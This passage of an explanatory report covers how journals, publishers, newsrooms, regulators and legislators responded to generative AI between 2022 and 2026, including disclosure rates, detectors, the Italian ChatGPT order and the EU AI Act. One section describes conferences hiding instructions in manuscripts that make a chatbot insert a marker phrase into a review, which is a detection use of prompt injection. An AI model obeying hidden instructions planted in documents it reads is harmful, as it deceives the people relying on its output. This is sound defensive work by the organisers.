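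The rules spread partly because conferences copied them. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences, and 29 of those policies borrowed closely from one of four professional societies. The societies wrote their policies in early 2023 and have since revised them one to four times, mostly in minor ways. None of the four specifies which details a disclosure should contain.

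### Estimating how much text AI wrote

To find out whether policies changed anything, researchers need to know how much AI-written text journals publish, and authors' own statements are unreliable. Researchers usually estimate the amount from word frequencies across thousands of papers. Chatbots often use certain words that scientists used to write rarely. *AI-generated text surges in research papers* (2025) gives "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcase" as examples.

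Suppose that "pivotal" appears in 1 per cent of abstracts that people wrote and 11 per cent of those that a chatbot wrote (both figures are invented). If 3 per cent of this year's abstracts contain the word, the simplest explanation is a mixture of 80 per cent human and 20 per cent AI text, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. An estimate from one word would be very unreliable, so He and Bu use every adjective in the abstracts and calculate which mixture makes the observed frequencies most likely.

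The result describes a group of papers, not individual ones. Scientists who have always liked the word "pivotal" do not distort it, because the human baseline already includes them. But it would become less accurate if scientists picked up chatbot vocabulary from their reading, or if newer models stopped overusing the telltale words.

He and Bu checked their estimates against three other methods. Two of these also count words, so it is not surprising that they closely match the main estimates (correlations of 0.94 and 0.98). The third, a commercial detector, is a more independent check, and it gave a correlation of 0.66 on a small sample of 30 abstracts a month.

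### Did the policies slow AI writing?

He and Bu applied the method to more than 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. The estimated share of AI text rose steeply from 2023, and its monthly growth rate did not differ significantly between journals with and without policies, whether He and Bu compared them by subject, country or open-access status. Growth was fastest in the physical sciences and in countries where English is not the main language.

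They then searched the full text of 164,579 papers for statements that the authors had used AI to help with the writing. Of the 75,172 published since 2023, 76 had one, or about 0.1 per cent. The rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, but they estimate that by then about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it, which implies AI use in about 17 per cent of papers.

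*Academic Journals’ AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, which *PNAS* published on 24 February 2026 (Price, 2026), has a stronger title than its evidence can support. He and Bu know which journals had a policy in 2025 but not when each one adopted it. A journal that adopted its policy in December 2024, for example, would count as having one for the whole period, even though nearly all of its papers were written before the policy existed. Publication delays make this worse, because a paper that appears in March 2025 may have reached the journal the previous summer. Both problems would make journals with and without policies look alike even if the policies worked.

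He and Bu acknowledge this and say their results do not necessarily mean the policies are ineffective. A critic made the same objection in a letter to *PNAS* titled "Policy snapshots cannot establish journal AI-policy failure". Wang and colleagues, who cite the exchange, conclude that researchers have documented the spread of AI policies better than their effects.

Among the journals that require disclosure, 96.8 per cent allow authors to use AI for writing and editing. These rules give authors no reason to use it less, so parallel growth is roughly what one would expect if everyone obeyed them, and doesn't by itself show that they failed. The word counts also can't distinguish using a chatbot to correct grammar, which most journals allow, from using one to write the argument.

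Disclosure is the better test because it is what the policies ask for, but the ratio of 40 to 1 can also include authors who followed the rules. Springer Nature's policy page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, exempts "AI assisted copy editing" from disclosure, so an author who used a chatbot only to polish the English did not have to report it. Some journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form, which a search of published papers will miss. Even so, the policies seem to have had little effect on openness, since two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with policies, about the same as the share of journals that had them.

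A cleaner test compares the same journals before and after a known date. Evanko and Di Natale, both of the American Association for Cancer Research, did this for peer reviewers at the association's ten journals. After the journals banned reviewers from using AI in late 2023, the number of reviews flagged by a detector each quarter fell from 46 to 34. They report a drop of more than half in their abstract, but those counts give a drop of about 26 per cent. With numbers this small, the fall could be chance. The upward trend soon resumed, and in 2024 the detector flagged 4.8 per cent of reviews.

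### Who discloses?

Disclosure rates vary enormously between fields and between ways of asking.

| Papers | Where authors disclosed | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 75,172 published papers, 2023 to early 2025 (He and Bu) | In the published text | 0.1% |
| Over 105,000 manuscripts sent to JAMA Network journals | To the journal, at submission | 3.3% |
| 25,114 manuscripts sent to BMJ Group journals | To the journal, at submission | 5.7% |
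| 3,216 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference | In the paper or a checklist | 40% |
| 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference | In the paper, ideally in its own section | 64% |

The JAMA figure comes from a 2026 news report, *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers*. The BMJ figure of 5.7 per cent comes from *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026). BMJ has required authors to disclose AI use since April 2024. The paper compares its figure with surveys in which 28 to 76 per cent of researchers say they use AI. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap between use and disclosure, because a researcher who sometimes uses AI may not have used it on the manuscript they submitted.

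The cancer journals offer a fairer comparison, because AI use and disclosure were measured in the same manuscripts. A detector found AI text in 23 per cent of the abstracts submitted in 2024. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use, although the publisher required it. If that means a quarter of those with AI text in their abstracts, less than 6 per cent of all manuscripts came with a disclosure, which is close to the BMJ rate, and about one user in four told the journal, far more than one in 40. Part of the gap He and Bu found may therefore come from disclosures that were made to journals but never published.

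Computer scientists disclose AI use much more often. They may use AI more, their papers in the table are more recent, and admitting to AI use is less embarrassing in their field. But the use they disclose most is one they think rarely needs disclosing. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Generating artificial data sets scored highest, at 4.0, while editing a paper for readability was among the tasks for which they thought disclosure was rarely necessary. Yet 96.5 per cent of the ICLR disclosures mentioned editing and 2.1 per cent mentioned artificial data, possibly because far more people use AI for editing.

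In 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common, the authors stated in identical words that they had used a language model only to polish the text and took full responsibility for the content. A detector classified this statement as AI-written. Disclosure rates can evidently be high even when the disclosures give readers no information about the paper.

### Why enforcement is weak

Editors cannot control what authors do on their own computers, and detectors help less than their error rates suggest. Evanko and Di Natale's detector wrongly flagged only 0.22 per cent of 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. But it could not distinguish text that a chatbot had composed from text that a chatbot had translated or edited, and most policies depend on that distinction. Wang and colleagues describe another test in which detectors identified most peer reviews that AI had written outright,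 but also classed some reviews as fully AI-written when the reviewer had used AI only for permitted polishing.

A detector's result can also depend on how it divides up the text. The organisers of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, screened 969 position papers in 2026. When they scored each paper as a whole, 28.2 per cent got the maximum AI score. When they scored the papers in windows of 100 words, the share with a high-confidence result fell to 12.7 per cent. An editor who rejected papers based on the first method would have rejected more than twice as many as one who used the second.

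Early enforcement therefore depended on authors being careless. In September 2023 the publisher of *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, said it would retract a paper in which a reader had spotted the words "Regenerate response", the label of a button in ChatGPT. The authors had pasted in the label along with the text.

Disclosing AI use may hurt authors. At the cancer journals, manuscripts with AI text were more likely to be rejected before peer review. Those manuscripts may have been weaker, but authors who hear of the rejections may still suspect prejudice. He and Bu suggest that authors don't disclose because they fear closer scrutiny and damage to their reputation, an explanation that also appears in the headline of Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). Researchers who are not native English speakers have another worry, because disclosing language help can reveal their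 background to reviewers.

Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, compares failing to disclose AI use to hiding a conflict of interest. He told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that he would describe it as "a lie" rather than caution. He wants publishers to end exemptions such as "light editing", which have no clear boundary, and to retract papers faster when improper use is obvious.

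The penalty for disclosing AI use probably depends on how much of the writing AI did. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite an experiment in which readers trusted research summaries more when a disclosure made clear where the text came from, but gave the lowest ratings to summaries written entirely by AI. If that holds for journal papers, authors lose little by admitting that AI polished their prose but much more by admitting that it wrote the paper, so those with the most to disclose have the strongest reason not to.

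### Tighter rules in 2025 and 2026

Publishers have responded by making their rules more specific. ICMJE (2026) gave AI its own section in January 2026. Its *Use of AI by Authors* now warns that failing to disclose AI use "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances", and its *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* tells editors to watch for authors who do not disclose it even when asked. According to RheumNow, JAMA bars AI-made clinical images except as part of a disclosed research method, and forbids reviewers to put manuscripts into outside AI systems. In August 2026 Springer Nature sorted AI uses by level of risk. The forbidden category in *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) includes delegating a peer review to a language model and using one without disclosure for a paper's core reasoning.

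Punishing faults that an editor can verify without knowing how the text was written is more promising than lengthening the list of prohibited uses, which does nothing to help detection. arXiv, the largest repository of papers not yet peer reviewed, had asked authors to report significant use of AI since early 2023. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere, because chatbots had made them so easy to produce. In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for researchers whose papers contain invented references or other obvious AI output, as Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reported. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, but careful AI ghostwriting will still go undetected.

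Conference organisers have also found a way to catch reviewers who use AI. They hide an instruction in the manuscript that a person will not notice but that makes a chatbot add a rare phrase or citation to its review. In tests that Wang and colleagues cite, the requested citations appeared in an average of 98.6 per cent of AI-written reviews. ICML, another machine-learning conference, used such markers in 2026, checked the results by hand and penalised reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to. The method works because organisers control the file that reviewers give to the chatbot. Editors have no such control over what authors give to one, and reviewers who know about the hidden instruction can remove it.

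### Magazines, booksellers and newsrooms

The first emergency outside scholarly publishing was at *Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine that pays by the word and takes submissions from anyone. Its editor, Neil Clarke, closed submissions on 20 February 2023, 82 days after ChatGPT's release. He had received about 700 genuine stories that month and 500 that he judged to be machine-written, many from people following online advice on making easy money. Closing stopped the machine-written submissions at once but also shut out every honest writer. Clarke reopened submissions the following month with extra screening.

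Amazon took nine months to introduce disclosure rules. From September 2023, it required people who publish their own books through its Kindle service to declare AI-generated text, images and translations. Authors who wrote a book themselves and used AI to edit it did not have to declare anything. Amazon does not show the declarations to readers, so customers can't use them to choose between books. That month it also capped new titles at three a day per account, a limit it can enforce without detecting AI.

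Newsrooms had a different problem because they were users of AI as well as gatekeepers. CNET, a technology news site, began publishing articles written by its own AI system in November 2022. After outsiders noticed in January 2023, it paused the project and corrected 41 of the 77 articles. The magazine *Wired* published rules in March 2023, and the Associated Press, a news agency, followed in August. The agency told its journalists to treat chatbot output as unvetted source material and not to use it for publishable text.

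Editors can dismiss reporters who ignore such a rule, a stronger sanction than journals have over authors, but newspapers also print work by outsiders. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* ran a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books did not exist. A freelancer had used AI to produce it for a company that supplies newspaper supplements. Later that year Jenna Russell of the University of Maryland and colleagues ran a detector on about 186,000 articles from American newspapers and estimated that 9 per cent were at least partly AI-written. They read 100 of the flagged articles and found that five disclosed the use of AI, not far from the rate at medical journals.

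News publishers moved faster to protect their own text. AI companies collect training material with crawlers, programs that copy web pages. In August 2023 OpenAI explained that a website could turn away its crawler by adding two lines to a file called robots.txt. By the end of that year, according to the Reuters Institute at Oxford University, 48 per cent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries had done so. Publishers could act quickly because each could decide alone and the change took minutes. But the file is only a request, which a crawler can ignore, and it doesn't affect pages that AI companies have already copied, so publishers who wanted stronger protection had to go to court.

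## How long did regulators and legislators take?

Government response times to ChatGPT range from four months to more than four years, depending mainly on whether officials already had a law they could use. Italy's data protection authority acted after four months, using an existing law that was not written for chatbots. China had rules for chatbots in force after eight months. The European Union's rules for the models behind chatbots took effect after 32 months, and California's law on companion chatbots took effect after 37. After four years, the British government still had no AI bill.

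The table counts completed months from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

| Date | Months | What happened | Stage of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | 4 | Italy orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | Existing rule enforced, provisionally |
| 13 July 2023 | 7 | News breaks of a US consumer-protection inquiry into OpenAI | Investigation under an existing rule |
| 15 August 2023 | 8 | China's generative AI measures take effect | New rule in force |
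| 1 August 2024 | 20 | The EU's AI Act enters into force, but none of its duties apply yet | New rule adopted |
| 2 November 2024 | 23 | Italy fines OpenAI €15 million (annulled in March 2026) | Existing rule enforced |
| 2 August 2025 | 32 | EU duties on general-purpose models apply | New rule in force |
| 1 January 2026 | 37 | California's companion chatbot law takes effect | New rule in force |
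| 2 August 2026 | 44 | EU chatbots must disclose that they are AI; fines for model providers become possible | New rule in force |
| 2 December 2027 | 60 | First EU duties on high-risk AI systems, after a postponement | New rule in force (planned) |

### Old laws, applied within months

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, their payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and the company responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy.

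The Garante could move this fast because it has an emergency procedure. Its four-member board normally decides such cases, but in urgent ones the president can issue an order alone, which lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next meeting, within 30 days. *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2023) records that the president issued the March order alone and that the board ratified it on 8 April. The Garante also had some practice, having issued a similar urgent order in February 2023 against the American maker of Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend.

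The four months do not include the time it took to make the law. The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, and the regulation began to apply in May 2018. Italy could go straight to enforcement because European legislators had already spent six years on the earlier stages of response.

The United States used a power dating from 1938, which allows the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. *The Washington Post* reported on 13 July 2023 that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records. The agency asked for details of complaints that ChatGPT had made false or harmful statements about people, and asked about the fault that had led to the Italian order.

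Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner, issued a preliminary enforcement notice in October 2023 over My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. It closed the case in May 2024, after the app's owner carried out a fuller risk assessment.

### Final decisions took much longer

These early actions were orders to stop, demands for information and warnings. A final decision on whether a company has broken the law takes longer, because the company has a right to see the case against it and to reply. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), which later heard OpenAI's appeal, records that the Garante notified OpenAI of the alleged violations on 26 January 2024, received its written defence in March, heard the company in person in April and adopted a decision on 2 November. That was 23 months after ChatGPT's release and three months after the AI Act, a new statute, came into force.

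Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) and announced the fine on 20 December. It had found that OpenAI used personal data to train ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis", as ABC News reported in *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

The Rome court annulled the whole decision, including the fine, on 18 March 2026, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main base. OpenAI had no recognised European base when it launched ChatGPT, but Ireland's authority recognised its Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had notified OpenAI of its accusations. The court ruled that the case should have moved to Ireland at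 that point.

The Garante had argued that it kept authority over the breaches it punished because they had ended before February 2024, and that it had referred the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge replied that an authority would then have to determine the nature of each breach before knowing whether it had the power to decide the case. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article by legal scholars, objects that the judge never showed how Ireland could gain power over conduct that had ended before the company had a base there. If the objection is right, a company could launch in Europe without a base, set one up while investigations are under way, and leave no authority able to punish what it did at launch. The judge's rule is easier to apply, but that gap would be a serious drawback. The scholars think the EU's Court of Justice may need to decide the question.

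Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations in 2023, and the EU's data protection authorities set up a joint task force that April. But the Italian fine was still the only final decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period when the court annulled it, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Under existing law, regulators therefore issued a provisional order very quickly but, more than three years later, had imposed no lasting penalty.

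### China made new rules without a new statute

China published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than two weeks after the Italian order, and the final version took effect on 15 August. The lead agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, accepted public comments until 10 May and approved a revised text on 23 May. Six other national bodies, including the education and public security ministries, also had to agree, and the seven issued the rules jointly on 10 July. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is an administrative regulation based on existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, so the national legislature did not have to vote on it.

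The agency had already written rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images and video. The rules are dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, although the agency made them public only on 11 December.

The consultation was short but changed the measures considerably. The draft covered anyone who developed or used generative AI products to serve the Chinese public. The lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Balance and Development*, point out that the final text expressly excludes research and companies' internal use, which relieved many businesses that wanted AI for their own staff. The final version also dropped the draft's own fines, according to PwC's Chinese-language briefing on the measures (2023). Where existing laws provide no penalty, officials first issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend a service that refuses or commits a serious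 breach. Publishing a strict draft early and softening it within three months gave companies notice of the coming rules, and the draft's mistakes never bound anyone, though a critic could take the changes as proof that it was hasty.

China regulated chatbots at an earlier stage of adoption than any other large country. Its companies opened their chatbots to the general public about two weeks after the measures took effect, so the rules were in force before most people could use a domestic chatbot. The government controlled when adoption could start by requiring services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment. A government that lets companies launch before any review can't get the same result by drafting rules faster.

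### The AI Act began before ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) says the public release of generative AI models "spurred" the Act, and uses it as an example of regulation that only follows harm. The dates don't support this, though ChatGPT's release did lead to changes in the draft Act.

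The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose. Software that screens job applications would count as high-risk and face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face none. A model that can screen applications, write poems and answer medical questions has no single intended purpose, so it fits badly into this scheme. In *General-purpose artificial intelligence*, a note for the European Parliament, Madiega (2023) reported that the draft had no specific provisions on such models and that scientists were warning of a loophole.

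EU negotiators were working on rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release and after months of drafting. According to EPRS's *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023), the Council wanted to impose some requirements on general-purpose AI but leave the details to later implementing acts. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so it had time to react to ChatGPT, and it wrote duties for the underlying models into the law itself. It adopted its amendments in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* file.

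The two institutions reached a deal in December 2023, after France, Germany and Italy had argued for leaving such models largely to self-regulation. The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August, 20 months after ChatGPT's release and 39 months after the proposal. ChatGPT made the Act more urgent but also added a dispute that the original proposal had avoided, so it is hard to say whether it sped up the negotiations or slowed them down. If the Commission had not proposed the Act before ChatGPT's release, a European law on chatbots would almost certainly have come later. A law first proposed in December 2022 that took the same 39 months would have entered into force in March 2026.

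### In force but not yet in effect

The Act's duties start on a series of dates after 1 August 2024. The first bans, on practices such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Duties on general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Companies must document how they built such a model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. But the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

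The rule chatbot users are most likely to notice is Article 50, which requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. The law firm COBALT notes that it has applied since 2 August 2026. That date came 44 months after ChatGPT's release and more than five years after the Commission proposed the Act.

High-risk systems, such as those that score exams or decide who gets a loan, were due to face the strictest duties from the same day. Those duties depended on technical standards. A statute can require an AI system to be accurate and robust, but an engineer needs to know which tests to run and what result counts as a pass. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards. A company that follows the resulting "harmonised standards" is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Without them, a company has to work out for itself how to prove compliance.

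The standards did not arrive in time, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on how AI companies should manage quality, in October 2026, and were still writing the rest. For general-purpose models, the Commission has not requested standards and instead points companies to a voluntary code of practice.

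In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council followed on 29 June. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

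The EU took 39 months to pass the AI Act and eight months to postpone part of it. The postponement was faster because an amendment is shorter than a whole statute and because the institutions had a deadline. If they had missed it, companies would have faced duties that nobody could yet explain to them in detail.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the postponement solved little. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gained time, since it left in place what she considers excessive demands on high-risk systems. The delay did give companies some practical relief, but her concern about the new dates is reasonable, because if the remaining standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in the autumn of 2027.

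The postponement affects consumer chatbots less than headlines about a delay until 2028 suggest, because an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, and the duties on general-purpose models and on disclosure kept their dates. The same amendment also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Legislators added the ban after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised pictures of real people around the start of 2026. It took effect less than a year later, on 2 December 2026, because a suitable bill was already going through Parliament.

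### American states acted before Congress

Congress has passed no general law on chatbots, so new American statutes have come from the states. An early one, in Utah, took effect in May 2024, 17 months after ChatGPT's release. It requires businesses that use generative AI with customers to disclose it when asked. New York's law on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person.

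California's companion chatbot law followed on 1 January 2026. It has similar requirements on suicide and disclosure, and adds protections for users the operator knows are minors, who must get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. When the law took effect, about 58 per cent of working-age Americans were using generative AI, so by this measure California acted after a majority had adopted it. Fewer people used companion chatbots, so the law may have come at an earlier stage of their adoption.

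The FTC turned to companion chatbots at about the same time, in September 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Using a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency had opened a consumer-protection investigation in summer 2026 and was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October it demanded testimony from executives at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. By then around 60 per cent of working-age adults were using generative AI. When the agency first wrote to OpenAI in 2023, only 18 per cent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT.

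The state laws may not last, because the federal government has tried to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot itself override a state law; that requires an act of Congress or a court ruling. The dispute continued through 2026. The order also asked Congress for a national law that would leave state protections for children in place, which would probably preserve much of what California and New York require of companion chatbots.

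Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies cannot sensibly follow 50 different sets of rules. The states' supporters reply that Congress has offered nothing to replace the laws it would cancel. Because of this dispute, a company deciding in 2026 how much to spend on complying with a new state law could not be sure the law would survive.

### Britain waits for other countries

Britain first responded in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, with a plan that created no new law and asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, in their own fields. Currie and colleagues contrast this plan with a bill that would have created an AI authority with binding rules. A member of the House of Lords introduced the bill without the government's backing, and bills without that backing seldom become law. In July 2024 a new government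 promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but more than two years later it had not introduced a bill.

On 30 November 2026, exactly four years after ChatGPT's release, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and independent checks. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Burnham had indicated these principles should come before a domestic bill. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September.

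There is a case for seeking an international agreement first, because most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies and a British law would have limited influence over how they are built. But an agreement among governments as divided as those of the United States and China needs more approvals than any law in this section, and it would probably be non-binding. If Britain begins drafting only after the 2027 summit, it is unlikely to have a law in force before 2029.

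### Where the months went

A response time has two parts, the wait before anyone makes a formal proposal and the time it takes to turn the proposal into a rule. About 26 of the 37 months in California's response passed before a senator introduced the bill in early 2025. The governor signed it that October, less than nine months later. China made a formal proposal after four months and turned it into a rule in another four. The EU took 39 months to pass its law, even though the proposal already existed, and the duties on models applied a year after that.

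New statutes can therefore sometimes pass quickly. In a state, two legislative chambers and a governor can enact a short law on one kind of product within a single session. In the EU, the Commission has to propose a law, then a qualified majority of the 27 governments and a majority of Parliament have to agree on one text, and all of them bargain over every part of it at once. The AI Act covers hiring software, medical devices and police cameras as well as chatbots, so a dispute about facial recognition could hold up a rule on chatbots that hardly anyone opposed.

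California's wait probably had more to do with evidence. Legislators took up companion chatbots after parents had blamed the chatbots for teenagers' deaths. The best-known case became public in October 2024. Currie and colleagues describe such late action as a general weakness of regulation, which tends to follow serious harm. They add that regulators often know less about a system than its developers do, and that the same chatbot can be low-risk when it answers customers' questions and high-risk when people turn to it for mental health advice. Since the risk depends on use, a law from early 2023 could easily have missed the problem, because few legislators then were thinking about teenagers who treat a chatbot as a close friend.

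Agencies with standing powers can act faster than legislatures because they need no new proposal, and one official or a small board can decide. But the company can appeal, and a court may then rule on whether the agency had the power it used. The Garante took four months to issue its first order. Three years after that order, a court overturned its final decision on that question.

Consultation added little time, and in China it took a month. But technical standards have already taken more than three years, and they come after legislators vote, when the public has mostly stopped paying attention.

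### Was the quickest response the best?

The Italian order led OpenAI to change ChatGPT. On 11 April 2023 the Garante set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of the month for the service to return. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training, let people object to that use, offer a way to correct or delete false information about them, and ask users for their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023), so Italians lost access for about four weeks. Privacy Laws & Business reports in *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* that OpenAI gave all European users a form to keep their conversations out of its training data.

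The Cross-Border Data Forum's article argues that OpenAI would not have done this voluntarily. The timing supports that claim, though it is impossible to prove because OpenAI was also under pressure elsewhere. OpenAI had offered no such tools in four months, then produced them within 17 days of receiving a list.

The other two conditions went less well. OpenAI had to submit a plan for real age checks, because asking users for their age stops only children who answer honestly. It also had to run an information campaign in Italian newspapers and on radio and television. The Garante later found that OpenAI had not run the campaign, and its 2024 decision ordered a new six-month one. The Rome court annulled that order too. The Garante had the most leverage while ChatGPT was offline, but it had let the service return before these two conditions were due.

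The block also disrupted programmers' work. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, using records from GitHub, a site for sharing code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose over the same period, which suggests that many people used them to return to ChatGPT. The order's real purpose was to change the company's behaviour, and it did that more effectively than it kept Italians off the service.

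Ireland's regulator acted much longer after ChatGPT's release than the Garante did, but earlier in the life of the product concerned. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause a plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards. The regulator had intervened before the training took place, when Meta could still change its plan fairly easily. The Garante acted after OpenAI had trained its model on Italians' data, and a form for objecting could not undo that. For some harms, then, the important date is when a company makes a decision it can't easily reverse, which may be long before or long after the launch.

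### No new statute does not mean no rules

Companies that offered chatbots in the United States in 2023 already had to obey laws against fraud, false advertising and unsafe products. In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases involving AI, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's. Private plaintiffs can also sue under existing law. A Florida mother sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to one of its chatbots. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025, relying on ordinary product-liability and negligence law. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

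Some lawyers think general laws should cover new technologies. Currie and colleagues discuss a 1996 argument by the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who compared internet law to a "law of the horse". Courts use the general rules on contracts and injuries to deal with people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them. Easterbrook argued that special rules for each technology would likewise be unnecessary and would soon be out of date. Currie and colleagues reject this argument for AI because its workings are opaque and its risks depend on how people use it.

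The record since 2022 partly supports both sides. General laws were applied to a data leak and a false advertisement within months, and no chatbot statute could have been applied faster. But general laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed or deceived. No general American law required chatbot companies to have a plan for users who talk about suicide, and until New York and California passed their laws, companies largely decided for themselves whether to have one.

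Old laws also leave unexpected gaps. Parliament drafted the Online Safety Act mainly for social media and search engines. In November 2024 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, explained that the Act covers chatbots that search the web or that users share with one another. As the law then stood, a chatbot that only generated its own replies to one person could fall outside most of it, although a teenager might find it hard to tell the two kinds apart.

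Rules that depend on an agency's choices can also disappear quickly. One of the FTC's five cases in 2024 was against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. The case ended in an order that stopped the company from offering that service. The law against deceptive practices had not changed by December 2025, but the agency, under new leadership, cancelled the order that month, saying it placed an undue burden on AI innovation.

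## Were institutions quicker or slower with earlier technologies?

Legislators responded to chatbots in fewer months than they took to respond to most earlier consumer technologies. But chatbots spread so much faster that adoption was higher when American legislators responded than it had been for radio or the internet. Both results depend on which rule counts as the response, and for the car that choice moves the date by 65 years.

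### The car: seven years early or 58 years late

In 1899, New York police arrested a cab driver, Jacob German, for driving an electric taxi at 12 miles an hour. They could do this without a law specific to cars. The colony that became New York had fined people for galloping with wagons as early as 1652, according to *Connecticut enacts first speed-limit law* (2009). On 21 May 1901, Connecticut became the first American state to pass a law on motor vehicles. It set limits of 12 miles an hour in cities and 15 elsewhere (Library of Congress, 2012).

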